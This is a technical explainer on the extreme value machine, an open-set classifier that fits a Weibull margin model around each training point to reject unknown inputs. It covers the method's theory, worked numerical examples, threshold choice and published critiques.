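# The extreme value machine: classifying and rejecting with a Weibull margin model for each training point

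## What problem does the extreme value machine address?

The extreme value machine (EVM) is a classifier that can label an input "unknown" instead of assigning it to a class. Like other supervised classifiers, it learns classes from labelled examples and sorts new inputs into them. It also estimates how far each class extends around its examples, and it rejects inputs that fall outside all of them. Rudd, Jain and colleagues proposed it in *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) for recognition systems that continue to receive new kinds of object after training, and a journal version followed in 2018. The name comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample.

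### Why ordinary classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs

Suppose someone trains a standard classifier on cats and dogs and then gives it a picture of a teapot. The classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities for cat and dog add up to 1, which leaves no probability that the picture shows neither. Far from the training data, one class often gets a much higher probability than the other, so the user can't reliably catch such pictures by rejecting inputs without a clear winner.

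A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a classifier represents two classes by their means, at 0 and 1, and scores each class by minus half the squared distance from the query to its mean. For a query at −0.5, the squared distances are 0.25 and 2.25, and softmax gives the class at 0 a probability of 73%. For a query at −10, they are 100 and 121, and the probability is 99.997%. The second query is far from both classes, but the classifier is more confident because softmax depends only on the gap between the scores, which widens as the query moves away.

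Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, pointed out this problem for classifiers built on class means. They also tried the obvious fix of rejecting any input whose top softmax probability is too low. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 100 unfamiliar classes mixed in, the classifier did about as badly with this rule as without it.

Neural networks can fail in much the same way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks whose units pass positive values through unchanged (or nearly so) and flatten or shrink negative ones. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it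 outward along a ray until it enters a region that it never leaves. Each score then changes at its own constant rate, so one class's score increasingly exceeds the others and its softmax probability approaches 1. This happens for almost any starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part within a region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident predictions, doesn't prevent this, because the gap between the top score and the others still grows without limit.

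Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image therefore cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. Not all classifiers behave as the theorem describes, either. The same paper proves that a radial basis function network, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), showed that adding a suitably built extra class also solves the problem of overconfidence far from the data. The EVM is more like the radial basis function network, because its scores fall as a query moves away from the training points.

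### Open-set and open-world recognition

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying samples of known classes while rejecting samples of unknown ones. Known classes are those the system has to recognise, and unknown classes first appear at test time. Some experiments also use negative classes, which the system sees in training or validation only as examples to reject. For a camera that identifies a firm's staff, the employees are the known classes, a stock collection of strangers' faces could serve as negatives, and a visitor whose face was in neither set is an unknown.

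Classifiers with a "reject" option are much older than the extreme value machine, but they mostly solve a different problem. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) explains that these classifiers assume every input belongs to a known class and reject an input only when their confidence is low. They would reject a picture halfway between a cat and a dog, but accept a teapot that had a confident "dog" score.

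In open-world recognition, the rejected samples also get labels, and the system adds them to its model as new classes. Bendale and Boult formally defined the task. The system must detect unknowns, choose which to label, obtain the labels from people and update itself. Each recognition function it adds must limit errors far from the data, as the original ones did. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) later formalised a version in which the system groups the rejected samples and creates its own labels.

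The EVM relies on distances between feature vectors. For images, these are usually deep features, the vectors that a trained neural network produces just before its final classification layer or at another late layer. For their ImageNet experiments, Rudd and colleagues took 4,096 numbers per image from a late layer of AlexNet, an image network that was already a few years old. The EVM doesn't change the network, so if the network maps an unfamiliar animal to the same point as a familiar one, no distance rule applied afterwards can tell them apart. Jafarzadeh and colleagues relay the suggestion that this kind of overlap is at least as big a problem as features that land far away. If so, it weakens the case for methods justified mainly by how they handle the far-away features.

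### Open-space risk

That argument rests on a quantity called open-space risk, the share of the region labelled as known that lies far from any training data. Scheirer and colleagues introduced it in 2013. In Bendale and Boult's version, one draws a ball of radius r around every training sample of the known classes, and then one big ball S_o that contains all those samples and plenty of empty room besides. Open space O is the part of S_o outside the small balls. For a recognition function f, which is positive where the classifier accepts a point as a member of the class and zero elsewhere, the risk is

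$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Suppose the training points are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and r = 1, so the small balls cover the interval from −1 to 3. Suppose also that S_o runs from −9 to 11 and that f equals 1 wherever the classifier accepts. A classifier that accepts everything above a single cut-off at −1 accepts 12 units of length, 8 of them in open space, so its risk is 8/12, or about 0.67. If S_o runs from −99 to 101 instead, the risk rises to about 0.96. A classifier that accepts only the interval from −1.5 to 3.5 has a risk of 0.2 in both cases.

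Open-set recognition, on this account, aims to minimise open-space risk plus a constant times the ordinary error on the training data. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Bendale and Boult proved that if a class score is a non-negative sum of suitable functions that decrease with distance from known samples, some threshold on the score can make the risk arbitrarily small, or even zero. But they noted that a classifier at the zero-risk threshold may generalise little or not at all. Rudd and colleagues claim a bound of this kind for the EVM too, though its practical value depends on the threshold and the features.

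The ratio is more useful as a guide to design than as a measurement. Someone has to choose r, and the integral weights all open space equally, whether or not real unknowns appear there. Geng and colleagues call the ratio a qualitative description, since nobody has information about the unknown classes during training. Even so, *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) uses the same fraction.

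### The Fisher-Tippett theorem and the Weibull distribution

To limit open-space risk, a classifier needs scores that fall with distance from the training data, and its designer must choose how quickly they fall. Rudd and colleagues use extreme value theory to determine the shape of this decline.

If you repeatedly draw a large sample of independent values from one distribution and keep only the largest value in each sample, these maxima have a distribution of their own. The Fisher-Tippett theorem concerns how that distribution behaves as the samples grow. If the distribution of the maxima, after suitable shifting and rescaling, converges to a limit that isn't concentrated at a single point, then that limit belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull. The theorem resembles the central limit theorem, which concerns averages, but it is weaker because it doesn't guarantee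 convergence.

Minima need no theorem of their own, because the smallest of a set of numbers is minus the largest of their negatives. Distances cannot go below zero, so their negatives have a ceiling at zero, and the reversed Weibull is the only one of the three families with a ceiling. Flip the signs back and it becomes the ordinary Weibull distribution. For a distance d ≥ 0, the probability of a value at or below d is

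$$F(d) = 1 - \exp\left(-(d/\lambda)^{\kappa}\right)$$

The scale λ sets the distance around which most of the curve's rise occurs, and the probability at d = λ is always 63%. The shape κ sets how abrupt the rise is. With κ = 2, the probability rises from 22% at half the scale to 89% at one and a half times the scale. With κ = 8, it rises from 0.4% to almost 100% over the same range, which is close to a hard edge.

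### What earlier methods lacked

Scheirer, Jain and Boult had already applied Weibull curves to open-set recognition in 2014, when *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* presented the Weibull-calibrated support vector machine (W-SVM). A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The W-SVM first uses a one-class SVM to discard inputs that seem too unlikely to belong to the known class. It then uses Weibull fits to a second SVM's scores to estimate whether the input belongs to that class and not to the others. The W-SVM was accurate, but it needed two SVMs per class and had no efficient way to add a class. Its recommended threshold also depended on the proportion of unknown classes in the test, which in practice nobody knows beforehand.

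Bendale and Boult's nearest non-outlier classifier (NNO) has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It stores the mean of each class after a learned linear transformation of the features, and it rejects any query that is farther than a fixed radius from every mean. Adding a class only requires one more mean, so updates take very little computation. But NNO uses the same radius for every class, however widely the class's samples are spread, and Rudd and colleagues criticize it for ignoring the distribution of the data.

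The EVM is an attempt to combine flexible boundaries with updates that require little computation. Of the other Weibull-based methods, people most often compare it with OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult built to replace a neural network's softmax layer.

### How to measure open-set performance

An open-set classifier can put a known sample in the wrong class, reject a known sample, or accept an unknown one. Different measures weigh these errors differently enough to change which method looks best.

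F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Precision P is the share of accepted samples that the classifier labels correctly, and recall R is the share of known samples that it labels correctly. Geng and colleagues advise computing both over the known classes only, with accepted unknowns counting against precision. Suppose a test has 100 known samples, of which the classifier labels 80 correctly, assigns 10 to the wrong known class and rejects 10, and 100 unknown samples, of which it accepts 20. Precision is 80/110, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.76. If the test instead has 1,000 unknown samples and the classifier accepts 200, F1 drops to 0.41, although the classifier still accepts 20% of unknown samples and its results on known samples are the same. So F1 scores from tests with different mixtures of known and unknown samples aren't comparable.

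AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the ratio of known to unknown samples. However, *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out that it measures only how well known samples are separated from unknown ones, so a classifier could mix up all its known classes and still have a high AUROC. *GHOST* (2025), which introduces a newer rejection method, objects that AUROC combines all possible thresholds, whereas a working system uses one.

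The correct classification rate (CCR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) avoids both complaints. For a rejection threshold δ, and a classifier that gives each sample one score per known class:

- CCR(δ) is the share of known test samples whose highest score belongs to the right class and is at least δ.
- FPR(δ) is the share of unknown test samples whose highest score is at least δ.

One picks a tolerable false positive rate, finds the δ that produces it, and reports the CCR there. The classifier in the example above has a CCR of 80% at an FPR of 20% in both tests. At an FPR of 100%, nothing is rejected and the CCR equals closed-set accuracy. Researchers still use the measure. *SmoothOperator* (2026), for example, reports CCR at an FPR of 5%. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that CCR can't always be reported at a low FPR, because some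 methods give so many samples a score of 1, to any reasonable precision, that no threshold yields a rate that low.

### The machine in outline

The EVM works in four steps.

1. **Fit.** Every training point serves in turn as an anchor, the point around which the method fits a distribution. The EVM finds the τ nearest training points of other classes (τ is the tail size), halves their distances to the anchor, and fits a Weibull distribution to these half-distances. Each anchor gets its own κ and λ. The score of a query at distance d from the anchor is the inclusion probability Ψ = exp(−(d/λ)^κ), which is 1 minus the Weibull function above: 1 at the anchor itself, falling towards 0 further out.
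2. **Reduce.** Many anchors in a class do the same job. If one anchor gives another point of its class an inclusion probability of at least the coverage threshold ς (0.5 in the main experiments of Rudd and colleagues), that other point is redundant. The EVM looks for a small set of anchors that covers the whole class and discards the rest. The anchors it keeps, with their κ and λ, are the extreme vectors.
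3. **Decide.** For a new query, each class gets the highest inclusion probability among its extreme vectors. The class with the highest value wins if that value reaches the rejection threshold δ. Otherwise the EVM returns "unknown".
4. **Update.** When a batch of newly labelled samples arrives, the EVM fits distributions around them, using the new batch and the extreme vectors it already holds, and then repeats the reduction over old extreme vectors and new points together. The training points it discarded earlier play no further part.

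## How does it fit a distribution around each training point?

The EVM fits a separate Weibull distribution for each anchor. Rudd and colleagues halve the τ smallest distances from the anchor to training points of other classes and fit the distribution to these half-distances, m₁, …, m_τ, by maximum likelihood.

As a running example for this section, suppose τ = 5 and the nearest points of other classes lie at distances 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 from an anchor. The half-distances are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6.

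Points outside this tail don't affect the fit. *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines* (Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues, 2022) describes the tail as a sphere around the anchor that reaches to the farthest of the τ points. Here its radius is 3.2. Adding a point of another class at distance 3.3 leaves κ and λ unchanged, while a point at 3.1 would replace the one at 3.2 and require a new fit. Points of the anchor's own class don't affect κ and λ either, however many are nearby.

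The points in the tail can also come from negative classes. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) used three training photographs of each of the 602 people to be recognised, and one photograph of each of another 1,070 people as negatives. They fitted distributions only around photographs of the 602, but each tail could include any of the roughly 2,870 photographs of other people. The negative photographs can therefore tighten the boundaries of the known classes without adding anything to the stored model.

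### The maximum-likelihood fit

Under a Weibull distribution, a half-distance m has the probability density

$$f(m) = \frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\left(\frac{m}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa-1} \exp\left(-(m/\lambda)^{\kappa}\right)$$

Maximum likelihood picks the κ and λ that make the product f(m₁)·…·f(m_τ) as large as possible. Setting the derivatives of the product's logarithm to zero gives two equations:

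$$\frac{\sum_j m_j^{\kappa}\ln m_j}{\sum_j m_j^{\kappa}} - \frac{1}{\kappa} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j \ln m_j, \qquad \lambda = \left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j m_j^{\kappa}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

The first equation doesn't contain λ, so a program can solve it for κ by trial and improvement, then put κ into the second equation to find λ. In the example, the right-hand side of the first equation is 0.279. The left-hand side is 0.259 for κ = 7 and 0.285 for κ = 8, and the two sides agree at κ ≈ 7.7. The second equation then gives λ ≈ 1.43. The shape κ is this high because the five half-distances are close together relative to their size. More scattered values would give a lower κ.

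### The inclusion probability

Each half-distance estimates how far the boundary between the anchor's class and the others lies from the anchor. The fitted distribution function F(d) is therefore the probability that the boundary lies within distance d of the anchor, and the inclusion probability Ψ(d) = 1 − F(d) is the probability that it lies farther away.

For the example anchor, Ψ is about 0.94 at distance 1.0, 0.37 at 1.43, 0.09 at 1.6 and 0.0000015 at 2.0, the distance to the nearest point of another class.

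This is a probability about where a boundary lies under the fitted model, not the probability that the query belongs to the class. The values for different classes need not add up to 1. A query can have a value of 0.9 for two classes at once. It can also have a value near 0 for every class, which allows the EVM to reject it.

A threshold on Ψ amounts to a radius. The condition Ψ(d) ≥ δ means that (d/λ)^κ ≤ −ln δ, and solving for d gives

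$$d \le \lambda\,(-\ln\delta)^{1/\kappa}$$

The right-hand side is the acceptance radius. With δ = 0.5, it is 1.36 for the example anchor. Lowering δ to 0.05 extends it only to 1.65, because the exponent 1/κ is small when κ is large. For an anchor with κ = 2 and the same scale, the same change would extend the radius from 1.19 to 2.48. A single δ for the whole model therefore has very different effects on anchors with different κ.

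### Why fit half-distances but score full distances?

The fit uses half-distances, while the score uses the query's full distance from the anchor. The two are comparable because a half-distance is also measured from the anchor, to the midpoint between it and a point of another class. Comparing them shows whether the query lies inside or outside the likely boundary. With straight-line distance, any query less than 1.0 from the example anchor must be closer to the anchor than to any point of another class.

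Multiplying the data in a Weibull fit by a constant multiplies λ by that constant and leaves κ unchanged. If the EVM fitted full distances, λ would be 2.86 and Ψ at distance 2.0 would be 0.94. The anchor's model would then include the nearest point of another class almost with certainty. Halving both the fitted distances and the query's distance would give the same Ψ as halving neither.

### How soft is the margin?

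Ψ can be well above zero at the margin, halfway to the other classes. Rudd and colleagues describe it as designed to be zero around there and add that the margin is soft, but it is softer than their description suggests. The equation for λ makes the average of (m_j/λ)^κ over the tail equal 1, so the geometric mean of Ψ at the fitted half-distances is always 1/e, or about 0.37. In the example, the five values of Ψ are 0.94, 0.77, 0.43, 0.24 and 0.09. A query 1.2 from the anchor, on the straight line towards the nearest point of another class, is only 0.8 from that point but still gets a Ψ of 0.77.

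The softness gives some protection against mislabelled training points. Suppose the nearest point of another class lay at 0.6 instead of 2.0, perhaps because of a wrong label. The half-distances would be 0.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and the fit would give κ ≈ 3.0 and λ ≈ 1.34. At δ = 0.5 the acceptance radius would shrink from 1.36 to 1.18, whereas a strict rule based on the nearest point would cut it to 0.3. But if the label was right, the anchor gives a genuine member of another class an inclusion probability of 0.91. The EVM would still label that point correctly, because the point is also an anchor, with Ψ = 1 at its own position, but nearby queries could go to either class.

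A larger τ includes points that are farther away, which widens the curve. If τ is large enough, the acceptance radius can extend past the nearest point of another class. Rudd and colleagues used τ = 75 on one dataset and 33,998 on another, and the next section covers how they chose these values.

### Is one half the right factor?

Later users of the EVM have treated the factor of one half as adjustable. Günther and colleagues replaced it with a multiplier and chose 0.7 for their face features. They based the choice on test results because the dataset was too small to set aside a validation set, but the results varied little with the multiplier. They note that with any value other than 0.5 the fit no longer describes the halfway boundary, although multiplying distances by a constant doesn't affect the argument for a Weibull curve. With large multipliers, many unknown faces got a probability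 of 1, so no threshold could achieve a low false alarm rate. In the example, a multiplier of 0.7 would raise λ to 2.00 and Ψ at the nearest point of another class from practically nothing to 0.37.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* instead tuned the multiplier on validation data, for three networks in each of three ImageNet tests. The best value was below 0.5 in six of the nine cases, 0.5 in two and 0.7 in one. So 0.5 is a reasonable default but often not the best setting. The EVM package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, also uses 0.5 by default.

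Both studies measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and this weakens the case for halving. For two vectors up to 90 degrees apart, the cosine distance from either one to the direction midway between them is only 25–29% of the cosine distance between the two. That could explain why low multipliers often did best on ImageNet, but it doesn't explain the 0.7 multiplier for faces.

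### From anchors to a decision

The EVM scores each class by the highest inclusion probability among its stored anchors, so the region it accepts is a union of balls, one around each anchor, each with its own radius. A class's region can have almost any shape because the balls can overlap and together curve around other classes.

A query can be assigned to a different class from that of its nearest anchor. Suppose a query lies 1.4 from the example anchor, which gives it a probability of 0.43, and 2.0 from a second class's anchor, which has λ = 3 and κ = 4. The second anchor gives it a probability of 0.82, so the query is assigned to the second class even though the example anchor is closer.

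An anchor gets a large scale when other classes are far from it, however tightly its own class clusters. If every point of another class were ten times as far from the example anchor, its acceptance radius would be 13.6 instead of 1.36. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, consider this the method's most important drawback. They object that the distance from one known class to another carries no information about where an unknown class will appear. The objection seems right to the extent that the EVM uses no other information. It matters less when the training set includes many classes, or negatives, that surround each known class.

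Rudd and colleagues also tried scoring a class by the average of its k highest inclusion probabilities. If a class's best anchors give a query 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.9 with k = 1 but 0.375 with k = 4, so a single stray anchor is no longer enough to assign a query to the class. With k above 1, the accepted region is no longer a simple collection of balls, and the formula for the acceptance radius doesn't apply. They searched k from 1 to 10 on data outside the test set and chose 4 for one benchmark and 6 for the other. Averaging improved accuracy by only 1–2% in these experiments, which date from 2017 or earlier. Later users have mostly done without it, and Koch and colleagues, *Large-Scale Evaluation* and the PyPI package all take the maximum. *COSTARR* (2025), which introduces a newer rejection method, describes the EVM as a whole as not much better in experiments than a good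 closed-set classifier.

### Choosing the rejection threshold

Choosing δ is awkward because the training set contains no unknown classes. Rudd and colleagues recommend Bendale and Boult's cross-class validation. One divides the known classes into groups, trains the EVM without one group, and tests it on a mixture of the remaining classes and the left-out group, which stands in for the unknowns. One repeats this for each group, then picks the δ that best balances correct labels and correct rejections. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) applies the same idea to a different classifier, leaving out a random subset of classes.

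For ImageNet, Rudd and colleagues used three groups drawn from the first 50 classes and tried values of δ from 0.05 to 0.3. For the example anchor, these values give acceptance radii from 1.65 down to 1.46. The held-out classes come from the same collection as the others, so the chosen δ suits unknowns that resemble the known classes about as much as the known classes resemble each other. A system whose unknown inputs are more or less similar to the known classes than this may need a different δ.

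They did not use this procedure for their other benchmark, the Letter dataset, which describes each image of a capital letter by 16 numbers. There, 15 randomly chosen letters were the known classes, and up to 11 others appeared as unknowns in the test. To match earlier work, they set the threshold by a formula:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{2C_T}{C_R + C_E}}\right)$$

C_T is the number of classes in training, C_R the number to be recognised and C_E the number in the test. With no unknown letters, δ is 0 and the EVM rejects nothing. With all 11 unknown letters, C_E is 26 and δ is about 0.07. Like the W-SVM's recommended threshold, δ depends on how many classes in the test are unknown, so the Letter results show how well the EVM does with a threshold based on information that wouldn't normally be available.

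Vignotto and Engelke complain that Rudd and colleagues propose no procedure for choosing δ to control the chance of rejecting a known sample, the error a statistician would usually fix in advance. This is a gap in the published procedure more than in the model, since a user who can tolerate rejecting 5% of known samples could score a fresh set of them and set δ just high enough to reject the lowest 5%. The user still wouldn't know how many unknowns would be accepted, because that depends on what the unknowns are like.

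### How does Ψ differ from a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel?

With κ = 2, Ψ has the same form as a Gaussian kernel, the bell-shaped similarity function common in SVMs. With κ = 1, it has the form of a Laplacian kernel, which falls off exponentially. The table compares the fitted curve for the example anchor with curves of these two forms, with λ refitted for each fixed κ.

| Distance from anchor | Fitted (κ = 7.7, λ = 1.43) | Gaussian form (κ = 2, λ = 1.36) | Laplacian form (κ = 1, λ = 1.34) |
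|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1.6 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2.0 | 0.0000015 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 3.0 | about 0 | 0.008 | 0.11 |

The fitted curve stays near 1 close to the training point, then drops steeply within the range of the half-distances. The other two curves start falling sooner and still give noticeable values to points as far away as the other classes.

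SVM theory relies on Mercer kernels, which are symmetric similarity functions whose table of values for any set of points has no negative eigenvalues. Rudd and colleagues point out that Ψ fails this condition when κ is greater than 2, which happens often, so they conclude that the EVM, unlike an SVM, isn't a kernel machine. The EVM also breaks the symmetry because each anchor has its own parameters. Koch and colleagues note that the inclusion probability of point B under point A's model generally differs from that of A under B's model.

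Fitting two parameters around every training point takes time, and Rudd and colleagues asked whether fixed values could replace the fitted ones. They plotted the fitted parameters for the first 200 ImageNet classes and for all the Letter classes. The scales were very close to 1 in both datasets, which they attribute to normalising the data beforehand. The shapes, κ, covered a much wider range and were distributed quite differently in the two datasets, so there was no obvious single value to use. When they tried κ = 1 and κ = 2 on Letter, open-set recognition was "very poor", although they give no scores.

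The example suggests a reason for the failure. At δ = 0.07, the threshold for Letter with all 11 unknown classes, the fitted curve has an acceptance radius of 1.6. The Gaussian form has a radius of 2.2 and the Laplacian form one of 3.5, and both extend past the nearest point of another class. A higher threshold would shrink both radii, so part of the failure may come from combining low shapes with a very low δ. Rudd and colleagues also report that fitted shapes are generally larger than 1 or 2. Their test rules out two low values, but a fixed shape of 5 or 8 might have done much better.

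The ImageNet scales seem too large for cosine distances. The scale λ is a kind of average of the half-distances, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Half a cosine distance is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only for vectors that point in opposite directions, which is unlikely for the nearest points of other classes. If Rudd and colleagues used 1 minus the cosine, as later EVM work does, their software probably shifted or rescaled the half-distances before fitting. Günther and colleagues fitted their Weibulls with LibMR, which stores such transforms with its fits, according to PyPI's *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library*. A shift would change κ as well as λ, so anyone who reimplements the EVM with a plain Weibull fit shouldn't expect to reproduce the published parameter values.

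## Does extreme value theory justify the Weibull fit?

Extreme value theory only partly justifies the Weibull fit. Rudd and colleagues call the Weibull form of Ψ "statistically guaranteed" under minor assumptions of continuity and smoothness, but their theorem covers only the single smallest half-distance as the sample size grows to infinity. The EVM fits the τ smallest half-distances in a finite sample. The proof also has a gap, and one of its premises fails when classes are well separated, which is when a classifier works best.

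### The Margin Distribution Theorem

The Margin Distribution Theorem states that the smallest half-distance from an anchor to points of other classes follows a Weibull distribution. It assumes that there are "sufficiently many" of these points, drawn from well-defined distributions, and that the margin distribution exists, is continuous and isn't concentrated at a single value. The proof applies the argument of the opening section to half-distances: the Fisher-Tippett theorem allows three families for the largest of their negatives, and only the reversed Weibull is bounded above, as these negatives are.

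The Fisher-Tippett theorem requires independent draws from one distribution. This assumption is reasonable for a fixed anchor and randomly sampled training points, but less so for near-duplicates such as successive video frames. The theorem also requires the rescaled minimum to converge, which the Margin Distribution Theorem assumes.

There is a common case in which the conclusion is right. Suppose that other classes have a positive, continuous density at the anchor's own position, in a feature space with p dimensions. The volume of a small ball of radius d is proportional to d^p, so the probability that a half-distance is at most d is about c·d^p for some constant c. With n independent points,

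$$P(\text{smallest half-distance} > d) \approx (1 - c\,d^{p})^{n} \approx \exp(-n c\,d^{p})$$

This is a Weibull curve whose shape κ equals the number of dimensions. Vignotto and Engelke derive the same exponent for distances from a query to the training data. So in this case the theory determines both the family and κ, and we only need to estimate the scale.

### Does a floor at zero imply a Weibull limit?

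The proof chooses the reversed Weibull because half-distances can't go below zero. This leaves a gap, because a lower bound on the data doesn't guarantee one on the limiting distribution. The Fisher-Tippett theorem describes the minimum after it is shifted and rescaled as the sample grows, and this can move the bound to minus infinity.

Suppose that the probability of a half-distance at or below d is exp(−1/d) for small d. Half-distances then have a floor at exactly zero, but values close to it are extremely rare. With n points, write d = 1/ln n + v/(ln n)², where v is the rescaled distance. For large n, 1/d is close to ln n − v, so the expected number of points with half-distances below d is close to e^v, and

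$$P(\text{smallest half-distance} > d) \to \exp(-e^{v})$$

This is a Gumbel distribution with its sign reversed, and v can be any real number. The lower bound at d = 0 corresponds to v = −ln n, which goes to minus infinity as n grows. The lognormal distribution also has a lower bound at zero, and its minima have a Gumbel limit too. The theorem therefore also needs an assumption about how the probability declines near zero, such as the power law c·d^p.

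In later work, *PRIVET*, Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues (2025) use nearest-neighbour distances to detect generative models that have copied their training data. They explain that the limiting distribution is Weibull or Gumbel, depending on the tail of the distribution of pairwise distances. They fit both by maximum likelihood and keep the one with the higher likelihood. The chosen curves closely matched their genetic and image data, so extreme value theory can describe real nearest-neighbour distances well. But they fitted one curve to the nearest-neighbour distances of many points, whereas the EVM fits a separate curve to the tail of each point.

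The choice between the Weibull and Gumbel families matters less when κ is large. If d is close to λ, then (d/λ)^κ is close to exp(κ(d/λ − 1)), so the Weibull curve is close to a Gumbel curve. For the example anchor from the previous section (κ = 7.7, λ = 1.43), the fitted Weibull gives Ψ = 0.94 at distance 1.0 and 0.09 at 1.6, and the Gumbel version gives 0.91 and 0.08, a difference that a user is unlikely to notice.

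### What if the classes don't touch?

Vignotto and Engelke object to the assumption that the floor is exactly zero, which they call restrictive and hardly possible to verify from data. A floor of zero at one anchor means that other classes can produce points arbitrarily close to it. If this held at every anchor, each class would lie entirely within the region where other classes can produce points, so no class could be perfectly separated from the rest.

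If there is a gap around the anchor, half-distances have a positive floor c. A Weibull limit can still be correct, but it needs a third parameter:

$$\Psi(d) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{d-c}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right) \quad \text{for } d > c, \qquad \Psi(d) = 1 \quad \text{for } d \le c$$

The EVM's two-parameter curve has no location parameter c, so it can fit a gap only with a larger κ and λ. A high fitted κ may therefore reflect a wide gap between classes, many dimensions, or both.

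If real classes have no sharp edges, the premise holds, but the Weibull limit still isn't useful for ordinary samples. A normal distribution, for example, has some density at every point in space, so the floor is zero everywhere. Suppose that another class follows a two-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean 10 units from the anchor. The power law that produces the Weibull limit holds only within about 0.05 of the anchor, and on average it would take about 4 × 10²⁴ points from that class before one fell that close. In any real sample, the nearest points come from a part of the distribution that the limit doesn't yet describe well.

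The premise, if true, also has the awkward consequence that every acceptance radius shrinks to zero as the training data grows without limit. With a fixed τ, adding data brings the τ nearest points of other classes closer to the anchor, and a floor at zero lets their distances become arbitrarily small.

### The smallest value and the τ smallest values

Vignotto and Engelke also object to the data the EVM fits. Fitting the distribution that the Fisher-Tippett theorem predicts requires the maxima of many samples. *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition* (2017) describes the usual procedure of splitting the data into blocks and fitting the distribution to the maximum of each block. For an EVM anchor, one could split 7,500 points of other classes into 75 blocks of 100 and fit a Weibull distribution to the smallest half-distance from each block.

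The EVM instead takes the 75 smallest half-distances from the whole set. These are the values beyond a threshold, so the Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem covers them instead of the first theorem. Under broadly the same conditions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). Rudd and colleagues mention this theorem in a footnote but don't use it. Other open-set methods do, including the sparse-representation method and *C2AE* (2019), which is built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input.

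For half-distances m with a floor at zero and a threshold u, the GPD reduces to a power law:

$$P(m \le d \mid m \le u) = (d/u)^{a}$$

The exponent a equals p in the overlapping case above. Its maximum-likelihood estimate is the number of half-distances m below u, divided by the sum of ln(u/m) over those half-distances. In the running example, the half-distances are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. With u = 1.6, the other four give a ≈ 4.2. The table compares 1 minus this fitted probability with the EVM's Ψ.

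| Distance from anchor | Weibull fit (the EVM's Ψ) | GPD fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1.6 | 0.09 | 0 |

The two curves are close. At δ = 0.5 both give an acceptance radius of 1.36, and at δ = 0.05 the radii are 1.65 and 1.58. The objection is correct, but switching to the right distribution would barely change the classifier in this example.

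The EVM's fitted Weibull differs in shape and scale from the distribution in the theorem, and this changes what Ψ means. Suppose that the power law holds exactly and the tail is large. Then (m/u)^p is uniform between 0 and 1, and the likelihood equation for k = κ/p becomes 1/k + 1/(k+1) = 1, whose positive solution is about 1.62. The EVM's fitted shape would therefore be 62% higher than the theorem's. The fitted scale is also too large. With p = 2 and τ = 20, the fitted λ is 0.74u, while the smallest half-distance has a scale of 0.22u, so the EVM's curve is more than three times as wide as the theorem's. With p = 16 and τ = 75, it is only about 26% wider.

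Rudd and colleagues use all τ values because the nearest point is only one sample, and they treat each of the τ points as one that might have been the nearest under a different sampling. This is a sensible way to stop one point from deciding the boundary. But under this reading Ψ summarises how far away the nearby points of other classes are, and the Margin Distribution Theorem no longer determines the form of that summary.

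### The premium for isolated classes

Vignotto and Engelke's main objection is that the EVM gives isolated classes too wide a region. This objection would apply even if the statistics were perfect, because multiplying every half-distance by ten leaves κ unchanged but makes λ and the acceptance radius ten times larger.

Suppose that every known member of a class lies within 0.5 of the example anchor, and that the nearest points of other classes are ten times as far away as before. The radius at δ = 0.5 then rises to 13.6. An unknown sample at distance 8 gets an inclusion probability of 0.99, even though it is at least sixteen times as far from the anchor as any known member of the class.

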